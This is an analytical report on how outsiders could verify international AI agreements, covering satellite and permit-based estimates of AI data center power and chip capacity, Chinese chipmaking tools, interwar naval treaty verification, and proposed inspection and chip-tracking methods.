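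Signs that China was working on the technology were already public. A team led by a former ASML head of light sources had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a research institute in Changchun had advertised uncapped salaries for lithography specialists. An analyst could have inferred an ambitious program from these, but not a working prototype. Even after the leak, the date of production was uncertain. The machine had generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

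In July 2026 Reuters reported that China had begun mass-producing less advanced machines, which use immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography and can make 7-nanometer chips by printing a layer several times. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 that has no website. The information again came from a person, although corporate records showed Aishengna's owners and an address it shared with a known lithography start-up. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027.

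So few machines will not replace ASML's soon, and JP Morgan analysts doubted that the machines were ready for high-volume production. But a machine built in Shanghai and delivered to a Chinese fab crosses no border and appears in no foreign company's sales figures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists domestic chip production among the ways to evade customs monitoring. As China makes more of its own tools, outsiders will lose part of the purchasing record, just as foreign suppliers had less to report once Japan made its own warship materials.

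## What outsiders can learn about a large AI data center

A large AI data center is easier to measure from outside than a fab, because much of the equipment that powers and cools its computers stands outdoors. An observer can count that equipment and estimate the site's IT power, the electricity its computers can draw. Converting IT power into computing capacity is harder, because the chips are indoors and chips differ greatly in how much computing they do per watt. Analysts usually give the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity.

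Two organizations have published their methods. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group compiles its database of AI data centers. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, compares satellite images of two sites with the public record. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

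The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that it then covered about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A year later Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On 3 December 2026 it estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024, so the sites it leaves out are not necessarily hidden.

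### Finding a site

The search usually starts with a written source. The *New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once Epoch AI's analysts knew the county, they scanned satellite images of it, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data center they had studied in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while looking in an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center.

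From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts look for three kinds of equipment outside the building:

- cooling units, which are usually rectangular, with fans on top, and stand on the roof or along the walls;
- backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in neat rows;
- a substation, the yard of transformers and cables that connects the site to the grid.

Substations in China are often indoors, which makes them harder to recognize. FAS adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

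Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and capacity of its generators. That capacity can indicate how much power the site uses, because companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less common at the largest data centers. Permits can also show buildings that a company has planned but not started. But some local governments do not publish them, and rules differ even more between countries. Analysts depend on permits as the attachés in Tokyo depended on published naval budgets, and a government can stop publishing either.

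### Dating the construction

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, which is sharp enough to show when a builder clears land and puts on a roof. FAS lists the stages of construction in order: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. Before the roof goes on, images of the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Similarly, observers could see the underwater shape of a hull on an open slipway only until its launch.

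The date when the computers start running is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei began clearing land in October 2023. Analysts counted the first building as operational from June 2025 because it looked complete and some of its cooling fans showed the colored blur that moving parts leave in satellite images. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above that building's cooling towers but none above those of a newer building, which still had a crane over it. They counted the newer building as operational in May 2026, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

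The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while *Yamato* took more than four years to build. Observers therefore have less time to notice a data center, but they can look much more often. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place every few days, whereas American officers visited the Sasebo yard about once a year in the 1920s.

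### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of a cooling system is a good clue to the power of the computers it serves. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans, ideally in images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. They then estimate the capacity of each unit from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The formula is:

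IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The analysts normally estimate the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for other owners.

Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which works out to about 212 MW. The match confirms their estimate of cooling capacity, but it does not test whether the computers' power can be inferred from that capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only about 79 MW of IT power for each building at the site. If both figures are right, much of the cooling capacity is spare or serves something else, and an analyst who assumed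 that Google had installed only the cooling its computers needed would have overestimated their power by more than a factor of two.

In theory, a unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. When its analysts compared the model's predictions with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. They expect an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 200 MW would usually mean the true power is between about 140 and 280 MW. The model is probably a little less accurate than the comparisons suggest, because the analysts adjusted it to fit the same reference data.

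Misidentifying the equipment causes worse errors. When the analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error of the same kind. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, but the model does not cover it because it has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as AI computers use more power in the same space.

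Analysts can reduce these errors by combining sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the substations were a better guide to power capacity than the cooling equipment. In 2024 the local utility published an image marking a planned 150 MW substation. Satellite images later showed another of about the same size, so FAS inferred that it would also supply roughly 150 MW, which was in line with the utility's plans for the site. Estimates based on cooling ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published total was 300 MW.

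### Announcements that images contradicted

Companies often announce their data centers with a completion date, which observers can check. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. FAS found an image from 3 April that showed unfinished foundations, and part of the steel frame still appeared to be missing on 22 August. FAS concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also missed its original target of opening by the third quarter of 2025, and its April announcement gave December 2026 for the first phase. Its earlier claim to have broken ground in October 2024 was accurate, and images show construction yards on the site five months before that.

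In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, got permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. By April 2025, photographs from a flight commissioned to photograph the site showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

Other firms have run similar checks on the whole industry. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the data company Sightline Climate found no sign of construction in February for up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026. In April, satellite data from the analytics firm SynMax suggested that about 40 percent of American data centers due that year might be late. The companies denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

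Khazna and the companies behind the delayed projects had a reason to exaggerate their progress, since announcements attract customers and investors. In the 1930s, Germany and Japan had a reason to understate what they were building. Exaggeration is easier to expose than understatement because the builder has said where to look, and images show that the equipment is missing. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that images would expose a government that was building more than it admitted.

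### What thermal images add

Ordinary images show how much equipment a site has but little about how heavily that equipment is used. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Thermal cameras record the heat a site gives off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day, because AI chips and their cooling run constantly. An office or an ordinary factory usually warms up and cools down with its working hours.

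SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, claims that its 3.5-meter-resolution images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) also says that the images can show which substations and cooling units are under load, so an investor could see that only one building on a supposedly finished campus was running. These are marketing claims, and the one that monitoring works regardless of weather is doubtful, because clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light. The company launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. FAS expects images at 3.5-meter resolution to show useful heat signatures from data halls, chillers and substations but leaves testing to future research. Epoch AI already uses thermal video from drones at some sites, but a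 drone has to fly nearby, which a foreign government can prevent.

Thermal images could correct an overestimate of a site's activity, since a building with 79 MW of IT capacity should give off less heat at half load than at full load. But two buildings drawing the same power give off about the same heat, even if one has chips several times better than the other's.

### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company reveals which chips it has installed and how many. Otherwise Epoch AI estimates which chips the owner was buying and assumes that they go into service about three months after the sale. It then calculates:

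number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the servers and other equipment, and is 1.74 for chips not made by Nvidia. At that overhead, a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 hypothetical chips that drew 1,000 watts each. The site would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents if each chip had four times the capacity of an H100, and about 29,000 if each had half. The building, the fans and the heat could be the same in both cases.

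Google has finished three buildings at its Omaha site, and Epoch AI expects it to add two more in 2028. The last three dates in the table are estimates, and the final column gives each building's added capacity divided by its power.

| Building | Operational | IT power | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
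| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

All five buildings have the same IT power, but the fifth would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. The site now has about 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW and would have 904,000 at 395 MW, or about 2.7 times as much computing capacity per megawatt. Someone who measured the power of all five buildings perfectly but assumed that Google had used the same type of chip in all of them as in the first would estimate 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the projected total.

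The projection is uncertain too. More than three quarters of the 904,000 would be in two buildings that Google had not started building by May 2026, and the analysts expect those buildings only because the company has cleared enough land for them. If Google's next chips are late or less efficient than the analysts assume, the total could be far lower even if the power estimate is right.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries. Huawei's Horinger campus has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents at 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, has 1,475,000 at 1,246 MW, or about 1,180 per megawatt. An analyst who measured Horinger's power and assumed it used American chips would overestimate its computing capacity by about two and a half times. Epoch AI avoids this error by assuming, with help from company disclosures,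 that the site uses Huawei's Ascend chips. But outsiders know less about China's newest chips than about Nvidia's.

An analyst who wrongly estimated that *Yamato* had 16-inch guns was in much the same position, because the size of the hull was not enough to determine the caliber. A modern analyst can also use sales records and laboratory analysis of the chips, as long as the chips are on sale.

### Users, purposes and links between sites

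Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are, and how much power they draw. FAS accepts that the images cannot show chips but argues that they can verify construction and allow broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support FAS's view fairly well for power, but they are less useful for learning what happens inside a data center.

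Ownership is often easy to establish, but the owner may not be the user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The Google Omaha entry marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the technology company ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at a 221 MW campus in the Chinese city of Ulanqab. Cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not show which AI developer uses it or how much of it that developer uses.

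Satellite images show little about what the computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Cooling equipment sometimes gives a hint. At Horinger, only two of the three construction zones have the cooling capacity that AI needs. But a building full of AI chips looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. The conversion to H100-equivalents also depends on the task. Epoch AI rates chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which developers mostly use for training, and notes that finished models are more likely to run in a less precise format. Using a different format could change how two chips compare.

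Images also cannot show whether several buildings work as one computer. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them, so its total for a site could describe one computer or several. A developer might also spread one project across distant sites that an analyst lists separately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and aerial images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. It notes that some other methods, such as whistleblower programs, could work even if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters of chips.

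### Would a secret large site be found?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes the most detailed case that outsiders would find a large AI data center. It argues that analysts can still find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An image classifier Joshua Clymer built in 2025 recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

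Below that size, the cooling equipment soon looks ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 would have nothing distinctive outside.

Large sites also leave traces in other records. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so even a 100 MW site would cost nearly $4 billion. Its builder would need to buy transformers, generators and cooling equipment and arrange a very large supply of electricity.

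Epoch AI and FAS are more cautious about whether outsiders can find data centers. Epoch AI says that some will be too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or databases, and that the many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing capacity. FAS doubts that analysts can reliably find even a very large data center from images alone unless they know roughly where it is, because the buildings may look too generic.

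These judgments seem to conflict with the 10 MW figure because they concern a different task. Clymer's classifier had to recognize a data center in images of known sites, whereas a real search has to find one among all the industrial buildings in a country. Hypothetically, if a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure depends on a single study. Even if a foreign government shared its electricity records, they would not be enough on their own to identify data centers, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone.

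Deliberate concealment makes a search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They use chip production to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, since a million good chips would be enough for a data center on the scale of Colossus 2. It also depends on an accurate count of production, which outsiders do not have for Chinese fabs.

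Even if satellites can still recognize sites down to 10 MW, the amount of computing that can escape them will grow with each generation of chips. A 10 MW site would have about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of computing to power in Google's first Omaha building, and about 51,000 at the ratio Epoch AI projects for the fifth. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, with sharper images and undisclosed sources, but the public record does not show how much better.

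China is the obvious place to test these arguments. By mid-2024, Chinese organizations had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers, according to a government-affiliated research institute cited in Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Public records can identify many operators abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, including each operator's nationality. The dataset had to use investment size as a proxy for computing capacity, and investment size reveals little about a site's chips.

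The best-documented Chinese sites were never secret. Huawei held an official ceremony when construction started at Horinger, and VNET, the company that runs the Ulanqab campus, has publicly described its work on large language models. The AI company DeepSeek did not announce the data center of about one gigawatt that it plans in the same city. Bloomberg learned of it from people familiar with the project more than a year before its expected opening, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Human sources also exposed the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, but only after it was working. A commercial project that has to hire staff and order chips in bulk is a poor test of what a government could hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the questions needing more research.

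## What declarations and inspections would add to watching from outside

An analyst outside a data center can estimate its power but not the number or type of its chips, much as foreign navies in 1938 knew that Japan was building battleships but not what they weighed. The builder can declare the missing figures, and an inspector can check the declaration. The naval treaties required declarations but provided no inspectors, and Germany, Italy and Japan all declared false weights. Several recent proposals for agreements on AI would include inspectors, and some would also build part of the checking into the chips.

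### What a visit to a warship would have shown

The German navy declared the correct length and beam of *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck* but gave false draughts, off by more than a meter in *Scharnhorst*'s case. A British officer who measured only length and beam would have believed the declarations, but the draught marks at the bow and stern would have shown that something was wrong.

The officer would also have needed to know how much oil was aboard. By the NavWeaps figures, *Bismarck* sat nearly one and a half meters deeper when loaded for battle than at standard displacement, while Germany had understated its draught by only 79 centimeters. Without access to the tanks, he would have had to accept the excuse that the ship was full of fuel. Checking them would have given him a strong case that the declaration was false, because 79 centimeters of draught on that hull meant about 4,600 tonnes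 of displacement.

*Bismarck* was still unfinished when war began in September 1939, so a check at completion would have come too late. An inspector who measured the hull earlier, on the slipway, would have found it fuller than the declared weight and dimensions implied, whereas an analyst in London could only guess at its shape.

Guns would have been the easiest thing to check, since an inspector could have measured the muzzle with a ruler. But a visit shows only what is there that day. An inspector who measured *Mogami*'s guns in 1936 would have found nothing wrong. Three years later, the Japanese navy began replacing them with larger ones.

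Inspection would also have produced evidence that one government could show to another. Britain, France and the United States accused Japan in 1938 based on reports that France said it could not confirm. Wasil and colleagues note in their work on AI that governments often classify the sources of their intelligence, which makes the intelligence a poor basis for open discussion in international forums. A draught reading witnessed by the ship's own officers would have been much harder to dispute.

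### Why the treaties had no inspectors

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the world wars, found no sign that negotiators of the naval treaties had considered a formal control agency. The treaties relied on good faith and on the traditional rule that a breach by one member released the others as soon as they detected it.

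Britain and the United States had already rejected international controls in 1919, when the victors discussed at Versailles how to supervise German disarmament. Both wanted each nation to be responsible for its own compliance. Only France and its eastern European allies were enthusiastic about supervision. France had considerable influence at Versailles but much less in the naval talks.

Inspection also looked unnecessary. Hall points out that a warship was easy to measure and hard to hide, and that no yard could build one in a hurry or convert it from something else. Negotiators who tried to limit armies and aircraft had none of these advantages. Hall's argument holds for the number of ships but is weaker for their weight. Observers could easily measure a ship only if they could get it into a dry dock, as the British did with the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*.

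The Admiralty pressed for Britain's 1935 agreement with Germany partly to get concrete facts about German construction, but the information it got included false ship weights. Hall still thinks the agreement may have helped Britain. It set a size for the German fleet that the British knew and did not fear, and without it they might have spent money they needed for aircraft on battleships. The false weights did not remove this benefit, because it depended on the total size of the fleet, which Britain could follow fairly well by counting ships.

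After the First World War, Allied commissions worked in Germany to verify the reduction of its army, navy and air force, but they could not enforce anything. When they thought they had found a violation, they complained to the German government and then to a Conference of Ambassadors, which tried to settle the matter diplomatically. The last resort was to occupy Germany's frontier provinces. Some of the Allies, particularly Britain, often thought this too drastic for the offense, and they increasingly ignored the sanctions.

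The 1968 study found little relationship between how closely a treaty's members supervised one another and how well they complied. Compliance seemed to depend more on whether the terms were negotiated or imposed by the victors, on whether they took account of each state's security, and on the signatories' sense of honor. This is weak evidence against inspection, because the victors most closely supervised the defeated countries, which had the strongest reasons to cheat.

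An inspection clause could not have covered *Yamato*, because Japan's treaty obligations ended ten months before the Kure shipyard laid the keel. Japan then refused even to exchange building programs with the British, so it would not have let them inspect its ships. Inspectors might have caught the overweight cruisers that Japan built while it was still bound by the treaties, but inspections would also have given the Japanese navy, which already resented the Washington ratio, another grievance.

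Japan's absence also weakened the limits on countries that did sign. Hall describes a chain in which each navy threatened the next, from the Soviet to the German, the French and then the British, so a small fleet outside the system could affect the largest one inside it. When Britain negotiated a naval agreement with the Soviet Union in 1936, the Soviet government demanded an exemption for its Far Eastern fleet. Britain accepted once it was clear Japan would not join.

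### What later readers took from the treaties

Harold and Margaret Sprout published the first serious history of the Washington Conference, *Toward a New Order of Sea Power*, in 1940. According to the historian Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the Sprouts thought the conference had prevented an arms race, which showed the value of taking risks for peace. But they also thought that it had relied too much on hope, and that the democracies had been slow to give up hoping. They concluded that an agreement should specify the details, police compliance and depend on good will as little as possible.

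The Sprouts wrote five years before the Nuremberg prosecutors made the true German tonnages public, so they lacked the best evidence for policing. Their advice nevertheless dominated the early Cold War. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear materials and plants. Sceptics in the debates over this and similar proposals cited the naval treaties as proof that an agreement needed tight enforcement. The treaties support that view only in part. Better enforcement might have exposed the Italian battleships and the Japanese cruisers, but it would not have kept Japan in the system, because Japan left lawfully, after giving the required notice.

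In 1973 the Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull warned that treaty limits on battleships had encouraged navies to develop aircraft carriers and submarines, and that limiting only intercontinental nuclear weapons might have a similar effect. John Maurer, in his chapter of the 1994 book, considers the Washington Treaty a success. He argues that an agreement was far from inevitable, and that the treaty and its 1930 successor held off a new generation of giant battleships for fifteen years, until Japan began the Yamato class. The powers managed this with declarations and whatever they could learn openly. Maurer attributes the treaties' collapse to Japan's expansion and the politics of the 1930s.

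Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022), written for an American defense institute, is more sceptical. Two of its five lessons are that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made, and that it moves competition into weapons the treaty leaves out. None of the five concerns inspection. The 1968 study had already remarked that the interwar agreements could supply "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance".

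### Ten ways to check an agreement on AI

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues described ten methods that could detect unauthorized data centers or unauthorized training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. They grouped the methods by whose cooperation each requires. A state can use the first group, national technical means, on its own. They stretch this category to include whistleblowers and financial records. Access-dependent methods require permission from the country under suspicion. Hardware-dependent methods require an agreement on chip design with the main chip-producing countries or companies.

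| Group | Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2024 | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Remote sensing | Large sites, from their appearance and heat | In use for arms control | Build underground, pump heat into a lake |
| National | Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and their purpose | In use in other fields | Keep the team small and secretive |
| National | Energy monitoring | Electricity use, and roughly the amount of computing | Exists, but little work on AI | Build inside a power plant |
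| National | Customs data | Imports of chips and equipment | In use for export controls | Make chips at home |
| National | Financial intelligence | Large hardware purchases | In use against crime | Buy through shell companies |
| Access | Data center inspection | Number, type and use of chips | Needs agreed standards | Hide hardware, falsify logs |
| Access | Fab inspection | Type and quantity of chips made | Needs agreed standards | Hide production capacity |
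| Access | AI developer inspection | Code, tests and safeguards | Needs agreed standards | Hide code, use an unregistered organization |
| Hardware | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Needs new hardware | Fake the location |
| Hardware | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | Needs new hardware and software | Alter the chip's software |

Most of the national methods would improve estimates that outsiders can already make. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating how much computing a site does from its electricity use, though they concede that this might detect only large violations. The estimate also depends on knowing which chips the site uses, since two buildings that draw the same power can differ greatly in computing capacity.

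Whistleblowers may know what a building's computers are for because they work there. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and in one case against the bank Merrill Lynch it awarded three people $83 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* singles out whistleblower programs and staff interviews as particularly useful. The European Union's AI Act already extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out. However, a government hiding its own project could stop its employees from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but those would need that government's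 consent.

### Inside the data center and the fab

An inspector in a data center could check which chips it is running. Guessing this from the power supply is the weakest step in the outside estimate. Under the 2024 scheme, every chip suited to AI could carry a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with a declared inventory. Chips could also log their activity, so that inspectors could check whether anyone had used them for a forbidden training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already puts numbered seals on nuclear material that show whether anyone has tampered with it. The New START treaty let American and Russian inspectors make 18 visits a year to count specific things, such as the warhead-carrying vehicles on a missile.

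The inspectors would not have to examine every chip. As an invented example, suppose a site declares 50,000 chips and 1 percent of them are of a different type from the one declared. The chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of these is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips at a site don't match the declaration, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent don't match, the chance falls to about 26 percent. The inspectors must choose the chips themselves, and the result covers only the rooms they can enter.

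*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes ways to deal with the other rooms. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities, and a similar check on data centers could show whether a builder had included hidden space for undeclared chips. Security cameras could show whether anyone removed or tampered with chips between visits, which would address the problem that *Mogami*'s guns illustrate. Data center equipment suppliers could also disclose their sales records in confidence, which might reveal an undeclared site.

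A site missing from the declarations is the hardest case, because inspectors need a reason to go there. The chemical weapons treaty allows challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. Wasil and colleagues suggest the same for AI. The suspicion would have to come from satellite images, an informant or some other outside source, and the host could use any delay before the inspection to hide the evidence.

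Instead of guessing at a fab's production, inspectors could set an upper limit on it by counting the lithography machines and measuring the floor space. If they found an EUV machine, they would know that the fab could make the most advanced chips. They could also see which wafers cross the bridge between SMIC's two fabs. To know how many of the chips worked, they would also need the fab's production records or a count of finished chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest registering chips at the factory for location tracking, which would also provide that count.

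Chip-based reporting could go further and alert inspectors when someone connected too many chips together or ran a forbidden operation. The mechanism would be in the firmware, the software built into the chip, where users would find it harder to replace. The closest precedent is a line of Nvidia graphics chips from 2021 that could detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The millions of AI chips already in use would lack the mechanism until their owners added it or retired the chips.

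### The objection from secrecy

Inspectors can learn more than a treaty requires them to know. If Japan had allowed a British officer to measure *Yamato* at Kure, he would have been next door to the arsenal that made its guns and armor. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that inspections of chip factories threaten intellectual property and that inspections of AI developers put proprietary algorithms at risk.

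Governments and companies have blocked inspection for these reasons before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the superpowers settled for satellites, seismographs and other means of watching from outside. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared inspections would expose its trade secrets.

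The usual response is to limit what inspectors see. Wasil and colleagues would let them see enough to rule out an unauthorized training run but not enough to learn exactly what the computers were doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with their remote monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that AI systems could eventually review a developer's code and report whether it complied without revealing the code. It also recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, because sharing a location would make monitoring and enforcement harder.

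These replies work when the secret is separate from what the treaty limits. For example, an inspector can count chips without reading a company's code. The replies do not help when the limited quantity is itself the secret, as the caliber of *Yamato*'s guns was. A government that regarded its total computing capacity as a military secret would likewise object to any honest count, however discreet the inspectors were.

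The inspections that could start soonest are also the most intrusive. Checking a few racks for tampering is useful only if the chips already monitor themselves, and Wasil and colleagues rank that technology among the least developed of the ten methods. Without it, inspectors would need to see inventories, logs and perhaps code.

The draft treaty on superintelligence relies on law to protect secrets. Its agency would have to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial information, and its staff would face criminal penalties for leaks. But the treaty also provides for declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to support separate verification by the United States and China. Penalties for the agency's staff would do little to reassure a Chinese company whose inspection results might reach the American government, or an American company whose results might reach the Chinese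 government.

The same draft would protect outside observation with a rule borrowed from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to verify compliance by national technical means and not to interfere with each other's. Such a promise would protect satellites that photograph cooling towers and substations, but it would help much less with counting chips, which are out of sight under an ordinary roof.
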